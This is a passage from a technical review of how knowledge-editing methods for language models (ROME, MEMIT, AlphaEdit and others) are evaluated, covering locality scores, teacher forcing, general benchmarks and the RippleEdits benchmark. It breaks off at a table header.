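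Putting the statement in the unedited model's prompt is also a simple form of in-context editing. It scores 0.63, better than any of the three edited models given the same sentence. That doesn't make in-context editing more local overall, because its prompt always contains the statement, while a model with edited weights scores about 0.8 when the prompt doesn't mention the subject.

CounterFact+ also changes how the methods rank. On GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning scores lowest of the three methods on CounterFact (0.71, against 0.76 for ROME and 0.77 for MEMIT) but highest on CounterFact+ (0.38, against 0.32 for MEMIT and 0.14 for ROME). The unedited model scores 0.52 on CounterFact+.

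Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, repeated the test with their own selection of edits and got nearly the same scores on GPT-J: 65% for the unedited model, 56% for constrained fine-tuning, 39% for MEMIT and 33% for ROME. But they warn against treating constrained fine-tuning's lead over the other editing methods as a success. On the newer Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 93% of the edited prompts but only 22% of paraphrases, compared with 15% for the unedited model. An edit that rarely carries over to paraphrases of its own prompt is unlikely to change the answers to other questions.

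Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues saw preliminary signs that edits become more specific in larger models, but the unedited models also improve with size. On CounterFact+, the gap between the unedited model and the ROME-edited one is 0.35 for GPT-2 medium, 0.38 for GPT-2 XL and 0.30 for GPT-J, which shows no clear trend. They did not test several simultaneous edits or multi-turn conversations.

### Probability that moves to a third word

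The Neighborhood Score's second weakness, which a better prompt doesn't fix, is that it compares the probabilities of only two words. In the Louvre example, the edit also made "Vatican" more likely, and comparing "Paris" with "Rome" doesn't detect that change. The two words usually account for only a small part of the total probability. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang et al., 2025) reports that the unedited GPT-J gives the correct object an average probability of 6% on neighborhood prompts.

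Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore add a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two whole probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{before}}\Vert p_{\text{after}})=\sum_{w}p_{\text{before}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(w)}{p_{\text{after}}(w)}$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ that could come next. The divergence is zero if the edit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the edited model assigns less probability to tokens the unedited model favored. The Neighborhood KL divergence is the average over all neighborhood prompts.

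Here is an invented example. Suppose that a model receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in" before and after an edit to the Louvre, and gives these probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rome | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Vatican | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| All other words | 0.87 | 0.28 |

"Paris" is still likelier than "Rome", so the prompt passes. The gap between them is still 0.08, so the Neighborhood Magnitude doesn't move either. Yet the model will now usually put the Eiffel Tower in the Vatican. With natural logarithms, and assuming that all the other words shrink in proportion, the divergence is

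$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.60}+0.87\,\ln\frac{0.87}{0.28}\approx-0.04+0.99=0.95$$

"Paris" and "Rome" contribute nothing because the edit did not change their probabilities. "Vatican" contributes a small negative amount, since the formula weights each word by its probability before the edit. Nearly all of the 0.95 comes from the other words, which lost the probability that "Vatican" gained.

On GPT-J, adding the edited statement to the prompts increased the Neighborhood KL divergence by a factor of about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but only 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning. No subtraction is needed because the measure compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt, including the added sentence.

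The ratios are more trustworthy than the published values, which are too small to fit the definition. ROME's value on CounterFact+ is 0.000018. On the same prompts, the average gap in probability between the old and new objects falls from 0.11 in the unedited model to −0.12 after the edit. By Pinsker's inequality, a shift that large requires a divergence of at least 0.026. The published values may be averages over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of sums. If so, the ratios still hold.

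A simpler remedy for the third-word problem is to pass a prompt only if the correct object is the model's most likely answer. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) uses such top-answer scores on the grounds that comparing two probabilities overestimates success. The comparison is still common, according to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), which criticizes it along with other locality scores.

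### Why mentioning the subject matters

ROME changes what a feed-forward layer produces at the last token of "Louvre". The model gives its answer several tokens later, and attention carries the change there. Attention lets each token draw information from earlier ones, with weights that set how much it takes from each. Wang and colleagues argue that after an edit, the final token takes far too much from the edited subject and too little from the rest of the prompt, including the subject the question is actually about.

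They gathered three kinds of evidence, mainly from ROME edits to GPT-J. In the first experiment, they recorded the edited model's internal outputs on CounterFact+-style prompts and pasted them into the unedited model, six layers at a time. Pasting in feed-forward outputs lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 4.59 percentage points, which is unsurprising because ROME edits a feed-forward layer. But pasting in attention outputs from the middle and upper layers also lowered it, by up to 3.74 points. The full edit lowered it by 5.26 points.

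They then measured how much the edit changed the final token's attention to the edited subject. Larger changes in attention correlated with a higher probability for the new object (0.55). The size of the edit's change to the model's internal state had almost no correlation with that probability (0.01).

A correlation doesn't show which is the cause, so Wang and colleagues also put the unedited model's attention weights back into ten consecutive layers of the edited model. The probability of the wrong object fell by 54% in one test and 90% in another. One test used CounterFact+-style prompts, and the other asked about other properties of the edited subject, where an edited model may output "New York" as the color of the Eiffel Tower. This is the best evidence of the three that excess attention causes much of the failure.

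The excess may arise because ROME searches for a value that makes the model say "Rome", and one easy way to succeed is to make the Louvre's representation attract so much attention that the model ignores everything else. Wang and colleagues prevented the search from exploiting attention weights in 100 edits to GPT-2 XL. About half of the edits still took hold firmly. For those, the score on CounterFact+-style prompts rose from 16% to 40%, compared with 56% for the unedited model. For the rest, the share of successful edits fell from 98% to 71%, so some facts seem to need extra attention to be edited in properly.

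The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the editing method for any attention head (one of several units that compute attention in parallel) that attends to the edited subject more than every head in its layer did before the edit. With the penalty, ROME's score on the CounterFact+-style prompts for GPT-J rose from 30% to 49%, compared with 62% for the unedited model. Success on paraphrases fell from 99.6% to 96.4%. That seems a good trade, though a sizeable part of the damage remains.

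Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT edits work through excess attention. They trained a single mask to undo many different edits by setting selected positions in the edited weight matrix to zero. On GPT-2 XL, a mask covering 10% of the matrix made the model prefer the original object again for 82% of ROME edits that were not used to train the mask. It also removed most of the excess attention in later layers. The edits had evidently overridden the old facts without erasing them. When they kept the mask in place while making new edits with ROME, the success rate dropped from 98% to 38%.

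If Holmov and colleagues are right, an editor of this type can't be made fully local without weakening its edits, but the last experiment doesn't quite establish that. The mask deletes whole weights, including their pre-edit values, so damage to the layer could account for some of the drop. Wang and colleagues' penalty also removed much of the excess attention while weakening the edits only slightly. Both results could hold if an edit requires some extra attention but ROME adds much more than necessary.

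### Newer models and methods

The figures for GPT-2 and GPT-J are history by now. Those models date from 2019 and 2021, and their scores say little about how badly an edit would behave in a current model. The failure itself has outlived them. Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, from 2025, show the same contrast between the two kinds of prompt, in percent:

| Llama-3-8B | Neighborhood prompts alone | With the edited statement in front |
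|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 87 | 64 |
| ROME | 82 | 52 |
| MEMIT | 83 | 31 |
| PMET, a variant of MEMIT | 81 | 32 |

ROME scores much higher here than on GPT-J, and MEMIT now scores lower than ROME. Model size alone doesn't explain ROME's improvement, because on GPT-NeoX, an older model with 20 billion parameters, ROME scored 9% with the statement in front, against 58% for the unedited model. Methods that store edits outside the original weights can also score poorly. WISE, one such method, scored 6% on GPT-J, against 62% for the unedited model.

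The evidence is less direct for AlphaEdit, the method that prevents any change to the outputs for a sample of preserved keys. AlphaEdit does well on neighborhood prompts that don't mention the edited subject. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports scores between 0.93 and 0.99 for single edits to three recent models. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) found a larger drop on CounterFact, with GPT-J's score falling from 83% to 75%. But neither result shows how AlphaEdit does on prompts that mention the subject, which is where ROME and MEMIT failed.

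There are signs that AlphaEdit's edits also depend on the subject's name. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tested questions that take two steps to answer. Models edited with AlphaEdit answered 30% to 58% correctly when the question named the edited subject, but 2% to 12% when they had to work out the subject. If the name triggers the edit, it could plausibly do so beside an unrelated question too, though this experiment didn't test that.

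Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested for the same behavior using negated prompts. They edited Llama-3-8B to say that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then gave it the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Across nine methods, including AlphaEdit, the model still produced the new object on 67% to 77% of such CounterFact prompts. They conclude that the edits link the subject's name to the new object, largely regardless of the words in between.

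Their claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong, since the figure for Llama-3-8B was only 4% to 8% on one of the four datasets. Their main results also omit the unedited model's answers to the same prompts, a comparison that mattered a great deal for CounterFact+. Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, so even an unedited model could complete the negated sentence with "English".

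## Choosing a score that registers change

A tester can compare the edited model's answers with reference answers from a dataset (a ground-truth measure) or with the same model's answers before the edit (a before-and-after measure). CounterFact's Neighborhood Score is a ground-truth measure, which checks, for example, that "Paris" is still likelier than "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. If a model that wrongly gave Kyoto as the capital of Japan switches to Tokyo after an edit to the Louvre, the switch counts as an improvement on a ground-truth measure and as damage on a before-and-after measure. For a locality test, it should count as damage, because the edit has nothing to do with Japan.

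*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* argues that the field should stop using ground-truth measures for locality. It illustrates three of them with the invented fact that a man called Mike works at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Under exact match, the model answers "Where does Mike work?" freely and gets credit only if it produces the reference string. The pairwise score extends the Neighborhood Score to answers of several tokens. It multiplies the token probabilities within each answer and compares the reference with a false answer such as "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Token accuracy is the token-by-token rule that testers use on zsRE. They feed the model the reference answer along with the question (teacher forcing), so the model always continues from the right words, even where it would have written different ones.

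### Three complaints about reference answers

A wrong answer after an edit doesn't show that the edit did damage, because the model may have been wrong before it. Before any edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers matched the reference on only 33% of sampled zsRE locality questions and 51% of those from CounterFact. On the remaining questions, exact match gives zero both to a model that keeps its old wrong answer and to one that switches to a new wrong answer, although only the second has changed.

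Valid answers also come in many wordings, and exact match often rejects them. "Illinois Tech" and "He's at IIT in Chicago" both correctly identify where Mike works, but both fail the test. Even on the CounterFact questions where the unedited model's answers agreed with the reference, it scored only 35.7% on exact match. On zsRE it scored 0.2%, although its answers agreed with a third of the references.

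The last complaint concerns teacher forcing. After "Illinois Institute of", almost any model will predict "Technology". If each word is one token, a model that has never heard of Mike could get three of the four tokens right and score 0.75. The pairwise score has a related weakness. A model may give "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" a higher probability just because the phrase is far more common.

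Guessable later words are mainly a problem on zsRE, because few CounterFact answers have more than one token. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) counted the tokens in the new answers of 3,000 edits from each dataset and found that 77.1% of the zsRE answers had more than one token, compared with 1.3% of the CounterFact answers. These counts cover the answers to the edited questions, but CounterFact's locality answers are objects of the same kinds, so most of them should also be single tokens.

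*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* nonetheless cites such biases to explain why even the unedited model gets only 89.3% on CounterFact's pairwise score. Missing knowledge explains the shortfall better than guessable words do. The model scored 97.6% on the questions where it agreed with the reference and 81.2% on the others, so the others account for almost nine tenths of the shortfall.

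### Top-k overlap

The paper's alternative needs no reference answer. The tester gives the same question to the model before and after the edit, lists the $k$ tokens that each version considers likeliest to come next, and calculates how much the two lists have in common:

$$\text{Overlap}_k(q)=\frac{|S_k(q,\theta)\cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}$$

The set $S_k(q,\theta)$ contains the unedited model's $k$ most likely next tokens after question $q$, and $S_k(q,\theta^*)$ contains the edited model's. For example, suppose the unedited model's top five continuations of "The Eiffel Tower stands in" are "Paris", "the", "central", "France" and "a", and after the edit they are "Paris", "Rome", "the", "Italy" and "a". Three tokens appear in both lists, so the top-5 overlap is 60%. The top-1 overlap is 100% because "Paris" still comes first.

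Top-k overlap falls between two older options. With k = 1, it is the usual locality score, which checks whether the most likely token is the same before and after the edit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the full distributions, but it has no upper limit and is hard to interpret as a score, whereas overlap is a percentage. However, overlap ignores probabilities and order within the list, so "Paris" could fall from first place to fifth without changing the top-5 score.

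In the paper's own results, a larger $k$ doesn't make the test consistently harder or easier, although the paper presents $k$ as a way to adjust difficulty. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raising $k$ from 1 to 10 lowered the CounterFact score from 76.8% to 73.8% but raised the zsRE score from 46.0% to 71.6%. On GPT-2 XL, the same increase lowered the zsRE score from 70.6% to 49.5%. Results for different values of $k$ are therefore not comparable, and a tester should fix $k$ in advance.

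### Weakening the protection on purpose

A good locality score should fall when an editor protects other facts less. MEMIT makes this easy to test because $\lambda$, the weight on preserving old associations, is a single number that a tester can turn up or down. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* varied it from 150 to 1.5 million, on either side of the usual 15,000, each time making 2,000 edits in one batch so that the effects of successive edits wouldn't blur the comparison. The models were deliberately not the newest, since newer ones may have seen the test questions in training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the results were as follows, with all columns except the first in percent:

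| $\lambda$ | CounterFact, exact match | CounterFact, pairwise | CounterFact, top-1 overlap | zsRE, token accuracy | zsRE, top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.3 | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 23.8 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 | 23.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 23.1 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
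| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

Across the sweep, the edit's effect on the outputs for preserved keys grew almost 3,000-fold in the first edited layer. The pairwise score changed by 2.6 points, while top-1 overlap fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. A researcher who looked only at the pairwise score could conclude that the protection hardly mattered.

On zsRE, token accuracy is a misleading measure of what the edits left unchanged, because it rises above the unedited model's score as the edits do more to the model. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are more extreme. With $\lambda$ at 150,000, its token accuracy was 46.5%, compared with 38.6% for the unedited model, although the most likely next token had stayed the same on only 17.0% of the questions. Exact match on zsRE also rose, from 0.2% to about 5% for the Llama model. A likely reason is that 2,000 edits in the form of a question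 and a short answer teach the model to give short answers, which match the references better, so a higher score can reflect the style of the edits rather than how much they left unchanged.

The case against the pairwise score is weaker than the Llama results suggest. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, weakening the protection lowered CounterFact's pairwise score from 85.5% to 68.5%, a clear drop. The paper also uses Kendall's $\tau$ to compare each score's ranking of the settings with their ranking by the edit's effect on preserved keys. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Top-1 overlap gets 1.00 on all three models, and the pairwise score gets 0.87, 0.97 and 1.00. These are strong correlations, although the paper describes ground-truth measures in general as weakly correlated. That description does fit exact match, which gets 0.20 on the Llama model. So the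 pairwise score usually puts the settings in the right order but can make the differences between them look negligible.

### Ranking ten editors

The choice of score also affects which editor looks best. The paper applied ten editing methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ranked them by locality on CounterFact and on zsRE, and checked whether the two rankings agreed. The average $\tau$ was 0.10 for ground-truth measures, so a method's rank on one dataset barely predicted its rank on the other. The average was 0.82 for before-and-after measures. On GPT-2 XL, the averages were 0.11 and 0.62, respectively.

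The average of 0.10 combines 0.28 for exact match with −0.09 for a comparison between the pairwise score on CounterFact and token accuracy on zsRE, so some of the disagreement comes from switching measures between datasets. The paper also assumes that a method's locality should be consistent across datasets, but an editor could change less of a model's other behavior when it installs true facts than when it installs false ones. On GPT-2 XL, WISE had the highest top-1 overlap of all the methods on CounterFact (80.1%) and the lowest on zsRE (0.8%).

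The individual results are more persuasive than the averages. On zsRE, two of the most disruptive editors had the highest token accuracy against the ground truth, AdaEdit with 48.0% and PMET with 47.8%. Their top-1 overlaps, 13.8% and 13.1%, were lower than every other method's except RLEdit's.

AlphaEdit and MEMIT make the most useful pair, since AlphaEdit is supposed to be the more protective. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, use AlphaEdit's update rule in their own method and set out the algebra. AlphaEdit multiplies the weight change $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ that removes every component acting on the preserved keys $K_0$, so that

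$$\Delta P K_0 = 0$$

With this guarantee in place, AlphaEdit can drop the term weighted by $\lambda$. In practice the projection is only approximate. The two methods compare as follows on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent except for the last row:

| | MEMIT, CounterFact | AlphaEdit, CounterFact | MEMIT, zsRE | AlphaEdit, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on edited questions | 97.4 | 95.6 | 92.3 | 90.8 |
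| Exact match | 23.4 | 24.1 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Pairwise (CounterFact) or token accuracy (zsRE) | 87.7 | 87.2 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| Top-1 overlap | 76.8 | 71.2 | 46.0 | 32.6 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

AlphaEdit is about as local as MEMIT on CounterFact and slightly more local on zsRE by the ground-truth measures, but it changes the model more on both datasets by the before-and-after measures. This doesn't make AlphaEdit less local in general. On GPT-2 XL the two methods were nearly level, with top-1 overlaps of 62.9% for AlphaEdit and 63.5% for MEMIT on CounterFact, and AlphaEdit slightly ahead on zsRE. AlphaEdit was also designed mainly to limit damage that builds up over successive edits, and this experiment made all the edits at once. The comparison does show that two models can have nearly equal ground-truth scores when one has changed considerably more than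 the other.

### What top-k overlap leaves out

One problem with top-k overlap is that it compares only the predictions for the first token of the answer. When asked where Mike works, a chat model may begin its answer with "Mike" both before and after an edit but name a different employer after it. The top-1 overlap would still be 100%. Conversely, if the unedited model answers "Mike works at Illinois" and the edited one answers "Illinois", the top-1 overlap is zero although both name the same employer.

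The second error may partly explain the low overlap on zsRE, where the edits seem to have taught the model to answer briefly. CounterFact's prompts are unfinished sentences that usually lead straight into the answer, so the first token is more informative there. This is a reason to trust the CounterFact results over the zsRE ones, even though the zsRE differences are larger.

The validation is also somewhat circular. The sweep shows that top-k overlap falls as the edit moves the layer's outputs for preserved keys further from their original values. But both quantities measure distance from the unedited model, one inside the network and one at its output, so they would be expected to move together. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* acknowledges that the strength of the protection doesn't fully determine how local an edit is. The experiments also don't check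 whether the changed tokens lead to answers that a reader would consider different, which is needed to show that the extra sensitivity is useful. The pairwise score's small decline on CounterFact could mean that it misses damage, or that most old facts still rank above the false alternatives and much of what top-1 overlap detects is rewording. Both are probably true to some degree.

The most basic problem is that every before-and-after measure counts all change as damage, even the changes that an edit entails. No choice of $k$ fixes this, so the tester first has to separate the questions whose answers should change from those whose answers should not.

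Huang and colleagues do so by scoring the two groups separately. For the set $\mathcal{C}_s$ of facts that should stay the same, they define a negative ripple rate:

$$\text{NRR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_s|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{C}_s}\mathbb{1}\left[f(q)=o_q\ \text{and}\ f^*(q)\neq o_q\right]$$

Here $f$ and $f^*$ are the model before and after the edit, and $o_q$ is the reference answer to question $q$. A question adds to the rate only if the model answered it correctly before the edit and incorrectly afterwards. Facts the model already lacked therefore don't count against the edit, and accidental corrections don't count in its favor. A corresponding rate covers the facts that should change.

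On GPT-J, AlphaEdit updated 66.8% of the facts that should change and damaged 71.2% of those that shouldn't. MEMIT updated 58.2% and damaged 65.9%. A single before-and-after score over all the questions would show only that AlphaEdit changed more, without separating correct updates from damage.

### General benchmarks as a locality test

Many papers check for damage with general benchmarks instead, assuming that a model that still scores well can't have lost much. The most common choice is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) tested whether MMLU can detect this damage. The paper studied edits that insert a whole passage of text instead of a triplet. MMLU had been the only locality test for such edits.

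For each edit, they collected a Wikipedia passage on a related subject that shares no facts with the edit, a random passage, and a short factual question. They then compared the edited model's output on each with the unedited model's output. Because the outputs can be long, they measured similarity instead of exact agreement, using BERTScore for meaning and ROUGE-L for overlap in wording. An unedited model scores 100 on both because it is compared with itself.

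On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the unedited model scored 64.18% on the MMLU questions, and the seven editing methods scored between 62.56% and 63.98%. On the purpose-built questions for the same edits, BERTScore ranged from 78.5 to 86.2 and ROUGE-L from 47.9 to 63.1. AnyEdit, a method designed for long passages, had the lowest MMLU accuracy of the seven but the highest BERTScore. On a second dataset, where the MMLU scores were just as close together, the two tests ranked the methods in a broadly similar order. MMLU scores may therefore sometimes show which methods disturb the model less, but the gaps are too small to rely on.

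Even the unedited model's answers get a BERTScore of about 63 when compared with the new facts, which the model hasn't learned yet. The useful part of the scale therefore starts well above zero, and a drop from 100 to 80 is larger than it looks. ROUGE-L, by contrast, can exaggerate change, since a long answer can keep its meaning while most of its wording changes.

Jeong and colleagues found a stronger version of the same result with ordinary triplet edits. Their method, KLOD, is a form of fine-tuning that stops strengthening the new answer once it reaches a set probability and penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of all the other words. They made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct and averaged its performance on five benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of mathematics problems. The unedited model averaged 62.11. KLOD and another method, UltraEdit, had nearly the same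 average, at 60.77 and 60.80, but KLOD scored 44.75 on locality and UltraEdit scored 6.38. When they removed only the penalty on changes to the other words from KLOD, its locality score fell to 9.15, while its benchmark average barely changed, at 60.78.

A multiple-choice benchmark misses this kind of damage for much the same reasons as the pairwise score. The model only has to rank the right option above a few fixed alternatives, a newly wrong answer can be offset by a newly right one, and few of the questions are closely related to the edited facts.

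Pohl and colleagues ran six general tasks on edited versions of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and most barely distinguished edited models from unedited ones. The exceptions were LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag, in which it chooses a sensible continuation. General benchmarks are worth running because a model that fails them is broken, but a model that passes may still be wrong about facts closely related to the edited one.

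### Supplying the answer word by word

Switching to a before-and-after measure doesn't by itself get rid of teacher forcing. The locality score in EasyEdit, a widely used software package for editing experiments, is a before-and-after measure that still feeds in the reference answer. In the definition that Jeong and colleagues give, the model's prediction at position $t$ is

$$\hat y_t^{\theta}=\arg\max_{v}\ p_\theta(v\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

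where $x$ is the question and $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$ are the preceding tokens of the reference answer. Locality is the share of positions at which the edited and unedited models make the same prediction. If an edit changes the start of the answer about Mike from "Illinois" to "Stanford", the two models disagree on the first word. Both then receive "Illinois" and agree on "Institute", "of" and "Technology". The score is 0.75, although a user who put the question to the edited model would get an entirely different answer.

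Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the usual scoring in editing research overstates the success of editing methods. They assembled 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and used them to correct a model's wrong answers. Success rates were about 96% under the usual scoring, but six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat under a more realistic procedure.

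The two procedures differ in four ways. The realistic one puts an instruction before the question, lets the model write its own answer, lets it continue until it stops naturally instead of cutting the output at the length of the reference, and has another language model judge the result. Yang and colleagues changed these one at a time on Llama-3-8b. They name teacher forcing and the cut-off as the two main causes of overestimation, but their results point mostly to the cut-off. Without an instruction, free generation lowered ROME's success rate only from 98.5% to 96.7%. Removing the cut-off lowered it from 95.4% to 47.8%, and lowered that of FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, from 100% to 20.2%. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another answered "April 1st" and then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Teacher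 forcing inflated success rates more when the question came with an instruction, where free generation reduced GRACE's rate from 41.2% to 3.6%.

These figures concern the edited facts, but Yang and colleagues also scored locality under both procedures. The results for Llama-3-8b on their dataset are below, in percent. GRACE, like WISE, stores its edits outside the original weights.

| Editor | Locality after one edit, customary scoring | Locality after one edit, realistic scoring | Locality after 1,000 edits, customary scoring | Locality after 1,000 edits, realistic scoring |
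|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 91.7 | 61.0 | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 98.2 | 92.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 88.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 99.4 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 10.4 |
| GRACE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

After a single edit, the first four methods look almost equally safe under the customary scoring, while FT-M stands out under the realistic scoring. After 1,000 successive edits, WISE appears to preserve three quarters of the model's other answers under one procedure and a tenth under the other. These gaps can't be attributed to teacher forcing alone, because the procedures differ in several respects.

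Free generation sometimes gives the higher score. After single edits from CounterFact, WISE's locality on the same model was 84.7% under the customary scoring and 93.1% under the realistic one. A plausible reason is that a judge can accept a reworded answer, while token comparison counts every changed word.

GRACE got perfect scores for preserving the model's other answers largely because the model rarely used the edits. After the 1,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to only 2.2% of the edited questions under realistic scoring.

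## Testing facts that follow from the edit

An editor can pass every locality test and still leave the model contradicting itself. For example, after an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the model may still place the museum in France. Locality tests miss this error because they check only that unrelated answers stay the same. Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark in 2023 to catch it. Most of the benchmark's questions are about changes that follow from the edit, and the rest are about closely related facts that should stay the same. Editing papers from 2025 and 2026 still report RippleEdits scores.

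### The six criteria of RippleEdits

Each entry pairs one edit with test questions that fall under six criteria. The examples below use the edit that gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What testers check | Example | What it tests for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the logic of the relation | Prince is now Carminowe's sibling | Entailed change |
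| Compositionality I | The edit combined with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's | Entailed change |
| Compositionality II | The edit combined with a fact that leads to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe | Entailed change |
| Subject aliasing | The edit under another name for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too | Entailed change |
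| Preservation | Other objects of the edited relation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Spillover |
| Relation specificity | Other relations of the subject | Prince still has the same mother | Spillover |

The two kinds of composition differ in where the edit falls in the chain. Suppose an edit changes $(s,r,o)$ to $(s,r,o^*)$. A Compositionality I question names the subject $s$ and requires a further fact about the new object, $(o^*,r',z^*)$, so the right answer is $z^*$. A Compositionality II question names another entity $s'$, linked to the subject by $(s',r',s)$. The model must identify $s$ before it can use the edit, and the right answer is $o^*$.

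Preservation applies only to relations that can have several objects, where an edit adds an object instead of replacing one. RippleEdits doesn't test neighboring subjects, which CounterFact covers, or distant facts. For example, Cohen and colleagues point out that their benchmark doesn't check whether an edit to the capital of France leaves the population of Poland unchanged.

### Generating the questions from Wikidata

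RippleEdits has three groups of edits. The 2,000 recent edits are true facts that entered Wikidata or changed there in the 250 days after July 2022, too late for older models to have learned them. The other two groups have 1,000 counterfactual edits each. The random group includes subjects with few Wikidata facts and subjects with many. The popular group is limited to subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022. For both counterfactual groups, Cohen and colleagues took the false object from another fact with the same relation, so France might get London as its capital. The three groups total 4,000 edits, but the abstract gives 5,000, a figure Cohen and colleagues kept in the 2024 journal version.

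They chose 54 relations and listed by hand which other relations depend on each one. Changing someone's mother, for instance, can also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. For each dependent relation they wrote a rule that computes the new answer, and they used these rules to generate the logical generalization questions. The relation specificity questions covered the subject's facts under all the remaining relations. A program built the composition questions by joining the edit to other Wikidata facts, and the aliasing questions from Wikidata's lists of alternative names. Handwritten templates then turned the triplets into sentences.

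The handwritten lists therefore determine which of a subject's other facts count as entailed changes and which count as spillover, and the paper's examples conflict on one of them. Under its sample rule for the sibling relation, siblings have the same mother. Applied to the edit, this rule would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too. Yet Prince's mother is also the paper's example of a fact that the edit should leave unchanged. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 questions by hand and found that all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical. But they were checking whether each object was the right type for its relation, which doesn't show that the expected answer follows from the edit.

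### Filtering out failed edits and unknown facts

A model can fail a question about Carminowe's siblings because the edit never took hold, or because it didn't know the other facts involved. To rule out both causes, Cohen and colleagues count an edit only if the edited model gives the new answer to the edited question, and they use a test question only if the model knew the relevant facts before the edit. If an edit changes someone's mother, for example, they ask about the person's new siblings only if the model could already name the new mother's children.

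On GPT-J, the filter kept an average of 760 of the 1,000 popular edits, with 76% of their questions, but only 801 of the 2,000 recent edits, with 33% of their questions. Different models are therefore tested on different questions, and stronger models are also tested on obscure facts that weaker models never learned. The scores cover only successful edits, so an editor is not penalized for edits that fail outright.

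The model writes up to 20 tokens in reply to each question, and the answer counts as correct if it contains any accepted name for the right object. This avoids the teacher forcing that inflates other scores, but an answer that gives the right name and then adds a wrong one still counts as correct.

### Results for weight editing and in-context editing

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with up to 20 billion parameters, and the editors' average accuracy over the six criteria ranged from 38% to 66%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the newest models tested date from 2023.

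Even these averages overstate how well the methods perform. Scores for subject aliasing never fell below 86.8%, because recognizing another name for Prince takes little reasoning. MEMIT averaged 49.6% for popular edits on GPT-2 XL only because it scored 100% on both aliasing and preservation. It averaged 24% on the other four criteria and scored 6.7% on logical generalization. Preservation also counts for a sixth of the average, although there is only about one preservation question for every two edits.

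The subject's popularity made a large difference. ROME's logical generalization on GPT-J was 53.8% for random edits but 5.5% for edits to popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because edits to popular subjects are more severe. Preservation, by contrast, was better for popular subjects.

No editor was best on every test. On GPT-2 XL, MEND scored highest on logical generalization, with 39.1% against 29.0% for MEMIT and 26.5% for ROME, but its scores on the two kinds of composition, 17.0% and 13.6%, were less than half of MEMIT's and ROME's. ROME scored about the same on both kinds, 37.9% and 37.7%, which is surprising because it ties a fact to the subject's name. By contrast, in later tests on newer models, AlphaEdit did much worse when the question didn't name the subject.

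For in-context editing, Cohen and colleagues put a sentence before each question, in the form "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince". This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, averaged over the three groups of edits. On GPT-3, whose weights are not public, they could test only in-context editing, with these results in percent:

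| GPT-3, in-context editing | Recent | Random | Popular |
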